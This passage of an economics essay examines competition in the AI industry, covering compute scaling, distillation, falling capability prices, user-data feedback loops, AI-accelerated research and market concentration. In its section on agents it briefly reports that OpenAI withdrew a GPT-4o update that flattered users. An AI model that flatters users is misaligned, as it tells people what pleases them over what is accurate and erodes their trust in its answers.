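A leader might also have methods that a newcomer cannot buy. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such methods matter. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six, a standard approximation. Then they fitted this equation:

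ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β·log₁₀(C) + period + company + model

In this equation, y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. The period term captures improvements that spread through the whole field, the company term captures how much better or worse one developer's models do for the same compute, and the model term captures what the other terms leave unexplained.

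Compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent across models from ten major developers. Company effects accounted for 14 to 18 per cent in the main result, and as much as 34 per cent in some narrower samples. Between a third and a half of the variation was specific to individual models.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier. The best model in the earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the latest was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about 5,000 times as much training compute. The equation attributes 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's score to compute and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which the authors summarised as 80 to 90 per cent. A newcomer with a great deal of compute could therefore come close to the frontier using ordinary methods, but one with little compute would fall well short even with brilliant methods. Entry is expensive,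 but no leader seems to have a secret method that would keep out a rival with equal compute.

Methods could decide which of four rivals with similar budgets led, because those rivals would differ little in compute. Compute explains a large share of the variation partly because it varied so much, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. The 14 to 18 per cent therefore does not prove that methods hardly matter.

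Methods also matter a great deal in smaller models. In the study, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient with compute than others, so a skilled team can enter the market below the frontier on a modest budget. Luck or experiment also plays a part. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A developer that can afford many attempts therefore has a better chance of producing an efficient model.

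The figures for the frontier are the least secure. Outsiders estimated the compute behind large proprietary models, although compute remained the main factor without those models. The analysis also excluded ten reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. Including them somewhat reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier. The leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so the 80 to 90 per cent figure describes an earlier generation.

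### Diminishing gains

Each further tenfold increase in compute adds less to a model's score. In the full sample, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scores 50 per cent would reach about 69 per cent with ten times the compute, 83 per cent with a hundred times and 91 per cent with a thousand times. The third tenfold increase adds fewer than nine points, compared with 19 for the first, and requires a hundred times as much additional compute.

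Large models may gain even less from added compute. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among the smaller models and 0.47 among the larger ones. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher than Llama 2's. The extra compute would account for about 1.7 of that difference at the larger models' rate, and for 2.9, more than all of it, at the full-sample rate. Compute is the largest factor at either rate, but by a smaller margin at the lower one.

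Small gains in a model's score can still be worth a lot. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model has to get every one right, and its mistakes are independent. A model that gets 83 per cent of steps right will finish about 2 jobs in 100, while one that gets 91 per cent right will finish about 15. Customers with such jobs might pay many times more for the better model, which could make it worthwhile for a developer to spend ten times as much on training. Diminishing gains therefore protect rivals only in work where customers will accept a slightly worse model.

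### Learning from the leader's model

A follower can save money by training its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy, and that a better base model helped more than extra examples did.

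Distillation has worked better since then. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 reasoning model, to train six smaller models. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding.

Some of the efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found in small models probably has the same origin. They tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a score of 15 per cent, and the compute needed to train it fell 50-fold over the period they studied. The last model in that series was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. The compute figure for Minitron seems to cover only the retraining. If so, part of the saving depended on someone having already trained the larger model.

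A follower also needs access to the model it wants to copy. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer can close such accounts and limit what its model reveals about its reasoning, but it can protect the model completely only by keeping it for internal use and giving up the revenue from selling it.

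### The falling cost of a given capability

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the model o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

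Roodman and Bye found that the cost of an AI capability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when it is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggested that developers can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. A buyer who can wait a few months therefore escapes most of the leader's market power over that capability.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a different estimate of the fall, between five- and tenfold a year. Test scores are an imperfect guide to the cost of useful work, since someone may still have to check the results and redo the failures. A price can also fall because a developer is selling at a loss, which may not last.

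Competition from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them, makes it hard to keep prices up. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thought this threatened the leading developers less than it seemed, because their own models also become cheaper at every level of performance. That may protect their sales only if they keep cutting prices. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, wrote that developers were turning to competition on cost after years of competing on capability.

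### A cheap copy and an expensive race

Matching an existing AI model can become cheaper even as training a frontier model becomes more expensive. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train this year, the cost of training a new frontier model quadruples each year, and the cost of matching any given model falls by 90% each year. Next year, matching this year's model would cost $100 million, while training a new frontier model would cost $4 billion.

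| Year | Training a frontier model | Matching the year 0 model | Matching the previous year's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | – |
| 1 | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $16 billion | $10 million | $400 million |
| 3 | $64 billion | $1 million | $1.6 billion |

By year 3, a university department could afford to train the model that only a giant company could train in year 0. But a newcomer needs 64 times as much money to reach the frontier as it did in year 0. The cost of staying one year behind also quadruples each year, so followers can keep up only if their budgets grow too or if somebody gives the models away.

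The price that matters depends on what people want the model for. If many firms sell a model that can do tax returns, the leader cannot charge much for that service or impose harsh terms, however far ahead it is in other respects. For most everyday uses, then, cheap copies help rivals compete and customers switch.

Relative ability matters more in a contest. A bank whose software can find the flaws that attackers would have used last year is still exposed to an attacker with a better model. The same is true of trading firms, armies and opposing sides in a lawsuit. In these cases, someone who gets a copy of a leading model a year late is still at a disadvantage against an opponent with a newer one. Political power is more often at stake in contests than in tasks like preparing tax returns, so a developer could have little market power over ordinary customers and still hold an advantage that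 worries governments. That advantage lasts as long as the developer stays ahead, even though each capability soon becomes cheap. It would last longer if a better model also helped its owner build the next one.

### From users to data to a better product

Anyone with enough money can buy compute, but data on how people use a product belongs to the firm that serves them. Korinek and Vipra thought that network effects, except those from data, were much weaker in AI than on a social network, because one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another joins.

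The feedback starts when people use a product and leave a record, such as a question, a correction or an answer they abandoned halfway. The developer can train the next version on these records if it has permission and some way to tell good answers from bad. If that version is noticeably better, some people switch to it from rival products. Their use then gives the developer more records than its rivals have.

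Each step can fail. A person who reads an answer and closes the window may have been satisfied or given up. An improvement may be too small for anyone to notice. Korinek and Vipra judged that user data was not the main source of improvement in AI models, which had learned mostly from text that other people had written.

Late entrants may also have to pay for training text that the first developers collected for free. Many publishers began to block AI developers' web crawlers in 2023, and by one count, 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's by the end of that year. Developers can partly replace such text with synthetic data generated by models, but producing it takes more compute.

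In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright worked out when learning from customers protects a market leader from competitors. Much depends on how soon extra data stops improving the product. In a 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article, they gave the example of a smart thermostat, which needs only a few days to learn a household's preferred temperatures. A new manufacturer can catch up in that time, so the leader's millions of past customers give it little protection.

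A leader's advantage also depends on whose experience the data improves. Hagiu and Wright call it within-user learning when a person's data improves the product for that person. This makes the person reluctant to switch, because a rival's product would have to learn about them from scratch, but it gives the leader no advantage with customers who are new to both products. In across-user learning, each person's data improves the product for everyone, so a small rival has a worse product to offer even to people who have never tried the leader's. A leader is safest when both kinds of learning continue for a long time.

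If extra data soon stops helping, the firm that is behind may have the advantage in competing for the next customer. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans for this result. Suppose one more customer's data would be worth $1 to the leader, which has already learned nearly everything it can, and $20 to a newcomer. If their other costs are equal, the newcomer can charge that customer up to $19 less than the leader.

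### What happened in web search

Web search has had this feedback for more than two decades, and Google has far more data than other search firms. In an antitrust case against the company, the American judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Of the 3.7 million different search phrases analysed in the same case, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Microsoft's Bing.

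Simple statistics suggest that a lead in data should help most with rare searches. Suppose a search engine uses clicks to estimate what share of people prefer one result to another. With 10,000 clicks, its margin of error is about one percentage point. A rival with nine times as many clicks would have a margin of about a third of a point, but users wouldn't notice the difference. For a rare phrase, the two engines might have 10 and 90 clicks, which give margins of about 31 and 10 points. The smaller engine's estimate would then be little better than a guess.

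In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Tobias Klein and colleagues found that with enough data, a small search engine could produce results about as good as Google's, and that the overall difference in quality came from less popular searches. They confirmed this by keeping the small engine's algorithm fixed and varying how much data it could use. In a 2017 paper, Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied changes in how long search engines kept their records and found little evidence that shorter storage made results less accurate. This is consistent with search quality depending mostly on recent data, though a newcomer with few users would still need a way to get that data.

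Better data does not seem to be the main reason people stay with Google. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with desktop users. Requiring Google users to make an active choice between search engines raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. Of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33 per cent wanted to keep using it. Many users whose default the researchers changed to Bing never changed it back. In the paper's model, correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing other obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points, while giving Microsoft access to Google's data on searches and clicks would have a much smaller effect.

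A leader can therefore keep customers through habit and mistaken beliefs even when its data gives it only a modest advantage. Korinek and Vipra expected inertia to protect leading AI developers as well. A good alternative adds little to a customer's freedom to exit if the customer never tries it.

### Whether agents strengthen the loop

An AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as repairing a program or arranging a shipment. Its work often produces clearer evidence of success than a conversation does. For example, a repaired program either passes its tests or fails them. Chat ratings are less reliable because people reward answers they enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed to the flattery.

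Agents also have more left to learn. Their tasks are long and varied, so many resemble the rare searches for which Google's extra data helped most. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee. Records of where agents fail in real offices could help developers close that gap, and the firm with the most customers would have the most records.

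Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported a similar use of feedback in September 2025. It retrained its code-completion model several times a day using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. One new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 per cent more often. Code completion is a simpler product than an agent, but the feedback was fast and improved the suggestions. Cursor was not a frontier developer, so the data may accumulate at the firm that owns the application rather than the firm that trained the largest model.

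Anthropic and OpenAI do not train on business customers' data by default, which limits how much they can learn across customers, and a company whose agents handle trade secrets has good reason to keep that default. Developers can also build practice tasks with automatic checks, which give some of the same clear evidence without any customers. A newcomer with enough compute can do this too, at least in programming and mathematics, where checks are easy to write, but a realistic copy of a hospital's billing department is harder to build.

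The stronger effect is probably within each customer. After a year, an agent may have a company's passwords, its templates, notes on which suppliers pay late and hundreds of corrections from staff. No other customer benefits from this, so it does not help the developer win new business. But the company would have to teach a replacement everything again, whereas a person who changes chatbots loses little more than old conversations. How hard it is to leave will depend a good deal on whether the company can export those notes and corrections in a form another developer's agent can use.

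## AI that does research and management

Leading firms have always depended on researchers, who are scarce and can resign, and on managers, who struggle to run large organisations. AI is starting to do both kinds of work. If a developer's AI helps build its next model, the developer might turn a small lead into a large one. AI that helps run a company might also let it keep growing past the size at which companies usually become slow and wasteful.

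### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower develops AI along exactly the same path as the leader but reaches every point L months later. If capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of:

lead = 2^(L/T)

Capability here means a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as how much work a model can do in a day for a given amount of money.

| Capability doubles every | Lead with a six-month delay | Lead with a two-month delay |
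|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |

When capability doubles every three months, the follower still improves as fast as the leader and stays six months behind. But six months now contain two doublings instead of half of one, so the leader is four times as capable as the follower. This larger advantage lasts only while progress stays fast. Six months after a return to yearly doubling, the leader would again be only 1.4 times as capable.

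The delay can also grow. A leader with more customers and money may buy the chips or hire the researchers that the follower needed. If that lengthened the delay from six months to nine, a leader whose capability doubled every three months would be eight times as capable as the follower, instead of four.

### Leaks, imitation and limited compute

The delay shrinks when know-how spreads. Researchers change jobs, developers publish papers, and rivals train their models on answers from the leader's models. If all this cut the delay to two months, the leader would be only 1.6 times ahead, even with capability doubling every three months. Anthropic evidently takes leaks seriously. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration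 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated reason was to hold back secrets that might help competitors move faster.

AI may speed up copying too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later. A follower with such a model can check and adopt published methods with little labour, but only if leaders publish them. Rivals can also learn a method by hiring people who understand it, but there may be few such people when AI agents discovered the method inside one company.

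Research also needs experiments, which take time on chips however quickly someone thinks of them. Suppose a share s of research time goes on experiments and other steps that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the rest k times as fast. Progress then speeds up by a factor of:

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

If s, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, is one half, then AI that does the other half ten times as fast makes overall progress only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, progress would be only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argued that faster coding can raise a programmer's output only up to a limit set by the rest of the job.

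Estimates of this limit differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate implied roughly 40 times. If Anthropic is right, AI labour alone will not soon bring the doubling time down to three months, and leads will stay modest. But scarce compute does not protect a follower that has fewer chips than the leader.

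### How much AI contributes to research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's research and development by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading when it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. It did none of the work with full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate Claude grader rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

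The jump in the index may overstate the change. The index counts a task only once Claude moves from collaborating to leading, so a modest improvement can add many tasks at once. Claude also did the grading, and it can lead a task without the task getting done sooner.

METR instead looked at the pace of progress, in an 11-week assessment that included interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the doubling time fell from twelve months to six, a developer with a six-month lead would be ahead by a factor of 2 rather than 1.4. But Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to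 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI can choose experiments well. This skill affects the compute limit because a researcher who reaches the same result in half the chip time has, in effect, twice the compute. They wrote eight research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

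Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 a run on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. By the lag formula, a six-month lead would mean 4 times the efficiency but only 1.3 times the quality.

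Unlike most research problems, each of these came with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. They also searched 540 of the models' submissions for components that did not exist in the published literature and found none. The experts produced none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time to invent one.

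The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied by chance alone, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

Models also remain behind people in judging which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Models' judgement within a project has been improving. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude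 matched human researchers' judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

So far, AI seems to speed up engineering and tuning more than discovery. If the next big advance needs a new idea, the leader still depends on people, and its rivals may hire them or read their papers. But the leader's AI is already a real help if the advance needs thousands of well-chosen experiments. Outsiders may not learn in time which kind of advance is needed. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a runaway acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

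### Keeping the best model in-house

Anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5, including a rival developer that wants help choosing experiments. As long as a leading developer sells access to its best model, competitors can use that model in their own research and train their models on its answers. They can do neither if the leader keeps the model for itself.

Suppose the leader's newest model doubles the speed of research, and the older model it sells speeds up research by 30 per cent. If a follower starts level with the leader but has only the older model, after a year it will have got as far as the leader had in about eight months. It will then be about four months behind, and the delay will keep growing for as long as the leader has the better model. If the leader sold the new model, both would work at double speed and stay level.

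A leader that withholds its newest model gives up revenue it needs to pay for compute. It can avoid this loss by selling last year's model and keeping this year's for itself, provided nobody else offers something better. A developer that is two months ahead would soon lose customers to a rival's new model, while one that is a year ahead can wait longer. Withholding is therefore easiest for the developer with the longest lead.

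Keeping models internal also hides a developer's lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. Including recent internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration to about 1.9. Rivals and governments that judge a developer by what it sells may not realise how far ahead it is.

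A developer could also use a withheld model to enter other industries. For example, it could open its own insurer and law firm instead of selling the model to existing ones. This would be profitable only if the developer could manage many different businesses, which companies have usually found difficult.

### Why firms stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase explained what limits a firm's size in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Buying things in a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a contract, and a firm avoids them by telling its own employees what to do. But organising people also has costs, which rise as the firm grows because managers have more to keep track of and make more mistakes. A firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying somebody else to do it. A bakery that employs its own delivery driver may still hire an outside accountant.

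Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) helps explain the mistakes. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and only the person on the spot has it. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, but the head office of a large company has the same difficulty. A regional manager knows which customer is about to leave and which machine is about to fail, but most of this never gets into a report.

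Owners also lose control as their instructions pass down through layers of managers, which Oliver Williamson modelled in 1967. Suppose every manager has eight subordinates, and 90 per cent of what the owner intends survives each step down. Each worker is paid $60,000 a year and would produce $100,000 if he did exactly what the owner wanted. With four steps, the firm has 4,096 workers, who produce about $66,000 each. With five, it would have 32,768 workers producing only about $59,000 each, so it would lose money on them even before paying their managers. If 99 per cent survived each step, those same workers would produce about $95,000 each, and the firm could go on adding layers.

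### How AI could make size cheaper

AI could plausibly raise that percentage. A system that reads every customer complaint can give an executive details that three layers of summaries would have left out. Copies of one model can run a hundred branches on the same instructions without competing with each other for promotion. But an executive who relies on the system's summaries cannot easily tell what it has left out or got wrong. If every branch relies on the same model, they may also all make the same mistake at the same time.

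Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig apply this reasoning to Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). Local knowledge is a reason to make decisions locally, because it is hard to write down and nobody at the centre could take it all in. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both obstacles, since it can turn what skilled people know into data and process far more of it than an executive can. They also draw on an economic theory of ownership, in which an asset should often belong to the person whose knowledge and effort matter most to it, because ownership gives that person a reason to develop the knowledge and make the effort. A restaurant, for example, may do best under an owner who knows the neighbourhood. If a chain can capture that knowledge in a model, there is less reason for local ownership, and both decisions and ownership may move to the centre.

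People first have to supply the system with knowledge. A manager who suspects that the system is being trained to replace him has good reason to withhold some of it, and what he knew about a customer last month may no longer be true. The argument is strongest for work that already leaves a full record, such as online retail or call centres, and weaker for work on a building site.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a broader version of the argument in *Balance of power* (December 2025). When someone with twice the resources can make more than twice the progress, the largest will keep pulling further ahead. If one firm is twice as big as another and grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 8, it will be nearly three times as big after 20 years. Buterin argues that two things limited this in the past. Large organisations suffered from distance, internal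 conflict and the difficulty of coordinating people, and know-how spread to everyone else as workers changed jobs and rivals took products apart. He thinks both limits have weakened, because automation lets a few people run operations across the world and a company can now let customers use a product without letting them examine or change it. He mainly proposes ways to make know-how spread again.

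Buterin's account fits a withheld AI model very well, since outsiders cannot use or study it. It fits the models on sale less well, because know-how has kept spreading through distillation and open-weight models. His point about coordination is harder to check, because nobody has yet run a very large company mainly with AI managers.

### The case for small firms

Coase noticed that inventions can make firms larger or smaller. He expected the telephone to make them larger, because it made distant employees easier to organise, but he added that most inventions also make it cheaper to use the market. AI can find suppliers, compare offers and draft contracts. If it lowers the cost of using the market more than the cost of running a large organisation, firms will buy more of what they need from other firms and get smaller.

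AI can also reduce fixed costs that used to give large firms an advantage. Suppose every firm in an industry needs $1 million a year of legal work, bookkeeping, design and translation, however much it sells. That adds $10 to the cost of each unit for a firm that sells 100,000 units and 10 cents for one that sells 10 million. If AI does the same work for $100,000, the small firm pays $1 a unit and the large one pays a cent. The large firm's advantage falls from $9.90 to 99 cents a unit, which the small firm may be able to make up for with better service.

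*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) cites a survey report in which many small businesses described AI as a way to compete on more equal terms and expected to adopt it more easily than large competitors with rigid organisations.

A firm with a small staff can still dominate a market. If ten people and many AI agents can serve a whole country, they may drive out a hundred local firms just as a large corporation would. Headcount would then be a poor measure of market power. That power would depend on whether another ten people could start a competing firm, which depends on whether they could get AI that is just as good.

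### Concentration among firms that use AI

Firooz and colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, modelled how AI affects concentration in the industries that use it. Adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first. When AI gets cheaper or better, the firms already using it cut their costs and gain market share, but some smaller firms also start to find it worth adopting and win some of that share back. The first effect is stronger until about 15 per cent of firms have adopted AI, so concentration rises up to that point and falls beyond it. Firooz and colleagues put current American adoption at about 18 per cent, so their model predicts that further adoption will reduce concentration.

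Firooz and colleagues compared their model with data on nearly 90 American industries, using the share of job advertisements that mention AI skills to measure adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, a one standard deviation larger increase in that share was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the top firm's share of sales, and of about 30 per cent in the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration. Between 2019 and 2025, both associations were close to zero. They see this as consistent with their model, although it shows only that the link between AI adoption and concentration has faded, not that AI has begun to reduce concentration.

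The measure also misses some of the firms that matter most here. A plumbing business can pay for a chatbot without advertising for an AI engineer, and the sales figures cover only listed companies. If AI were helping thousands of small private firms, these data would barely show it.

Other studies that Firooz and colleagues cite suggest that which firms benefit depends on the kind of AI. Roxana Mihet and colleagues found that cheaper computing, after Amazon launched its cloud service, favoured large firms with a lot of data, while better language models helped smaller firms that had used AI less. Researchers studying pricing algorithms, however, found that large firms are more likely to adopt them, and that adoption is associated with faster growth and higher markups, the margins between price and the cost of an extra unit.

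Markups may rise even where concentration falls, so customers could have more sellers to choose from and still pay prices further above cost. In the San Francisco model, better and cheaper AI lowers adopters' costs, and they keep part of the saving. Consistent with this, industries where AI hiring grew faster also had faster-growing markups, both before and after 2019.

The forecast of falling concentration also assumes that the market for AI is competitive. In the model, there are many AI producers, new ones can enter, and every firm that pays the fixed cost can buy the AI it needs. Small firms catch up because no producer can refuse to supply them. They could not catch up if a developer kept its best AI for itself and entered their industry.

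## How competitive the AI industry is now

Small firms can use AI to catch up with large ones only if developers compete to supply them. Dozens of companies now develop language models, and customers can switch between them fairly easily. Far fewer companies sell the chips and computing capacity the models need, and some of these companies also sell models.

### Entry and prices

According to the OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers offering the best quality available at a given price has risen from two to eight over three years. This group includes technology giants and specialised newcomers from the United States and China, and developers usually stay in it for only a few months.

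A developer with a mediocre model can be among the eight if nobody sells equal quality for less, so the count doesn't show how many developers can match the best model. A bank that needs the most capable model may have two or three suppliers, while a dentist who wants help with appointment letters has many more. The OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic because few firms can afford to enter.

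The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Other estimates of the decline are much larger. Roodman and Bye's estimate of 13-fold a year would mean that prices fell more than 300-fold over the same period. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed test score, whereas the OECD's index covers many models, probably including expensive ones whose prices fell less.

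A customer's bill can rise even as token prices fall, because agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If a token costs a fifth as much but a task takes 20 times as many, the task costs four times as much.

### How readily customers switch

Much of the evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. A buyer there can change models by editing one string of text in a program, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from about 12 billion tokens in early 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026.

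*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and found that the leading models and developers changed often and that no model was ahead in every use. An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that a new model gains users quickly and that its usage levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly took customers from competitors, while others mainly brought in new customers.

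OpenAI has lost ground outside this marketplace too. In June 2026 ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below half for the first time (Hale 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), although it still had more than a billion monthly users. Google's Gemini was gaining. Among businesses that connect their own software to a model, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) puts Anthropic at 32 per cent of usage, OpenAI at 25 per cent and Google at 20 per cent. Being first to market gave OpenAI an advantage in 2024, but did not keep it in the lead among these customers.

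Control of another popular product has not guaranteed success in AI either. Microsoft's Windows runs on about 70 per cent of desktop computers, yet Microsoft's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8 to 11.5 per cent, according to figures cited in *The Inference Bottleneck*. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also built one of its new assistants on Anthropic's technology. If defaults and habit were as powerful in AI as in web search, Microsoft should have done better.

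Most customers still use one model at a time. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were trying several models, but most used one much more than the others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8 per cent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, and that the typical application sent all its tokens to one. Competition can still be strong, provided that customers switch when a better model appears.

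Customers may be getting harder for rivals to win over. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website had risen from 25 to 45 per cent. They may be staying because Claude has improved or because switching has become more inconvenient, and the retention rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A better test would be how many users left after a rival released a clearly better product.

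### Competition from open-weight models

Any company with suitable computers can sell access to an open-weight model, so its developer cannot keep the price far above the cost of running it. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence. Open models also compete with one another. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled more than half of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter. A year later, no model handled more than a quarter, according to *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens.

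Open models also catch up faster than they used to. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle and Yue found that open models averaged 89.6 per cent of closed models' performance and usually matched a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Closed developers may release something better in that time, so a follower can match every model three months late and never lead. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, noted in September that the best American models were all closed, although the gap was narrowing.

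*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64 to 23 per cent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens, even though their traffic rose nearly fortyfold over the same period, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Open models accounted for most of the growth.

Customers also spend most of their money on closed models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that open-weight models received about 15 per cent of customer spending on OpenRouter, roughly a third of their share of tokens. This implies that they supplied about 45 per cent of tokens and that customers paid between four and five times as much per token for closed models.

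Many buyers of closed models pay a large premium that looks unnecessary on benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers who switched to higher-scoring open models could cut their costs by more than 70 per cent. Some customers may not have looked at the alternatives. Others may want security guarantees or support, or may do work in which a few extra mistakes cost more than the tokens. The developers of closed models have some market power in all these cases, but they would lose it more easily if it depends on customers not knowing their options.

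### The concentration index

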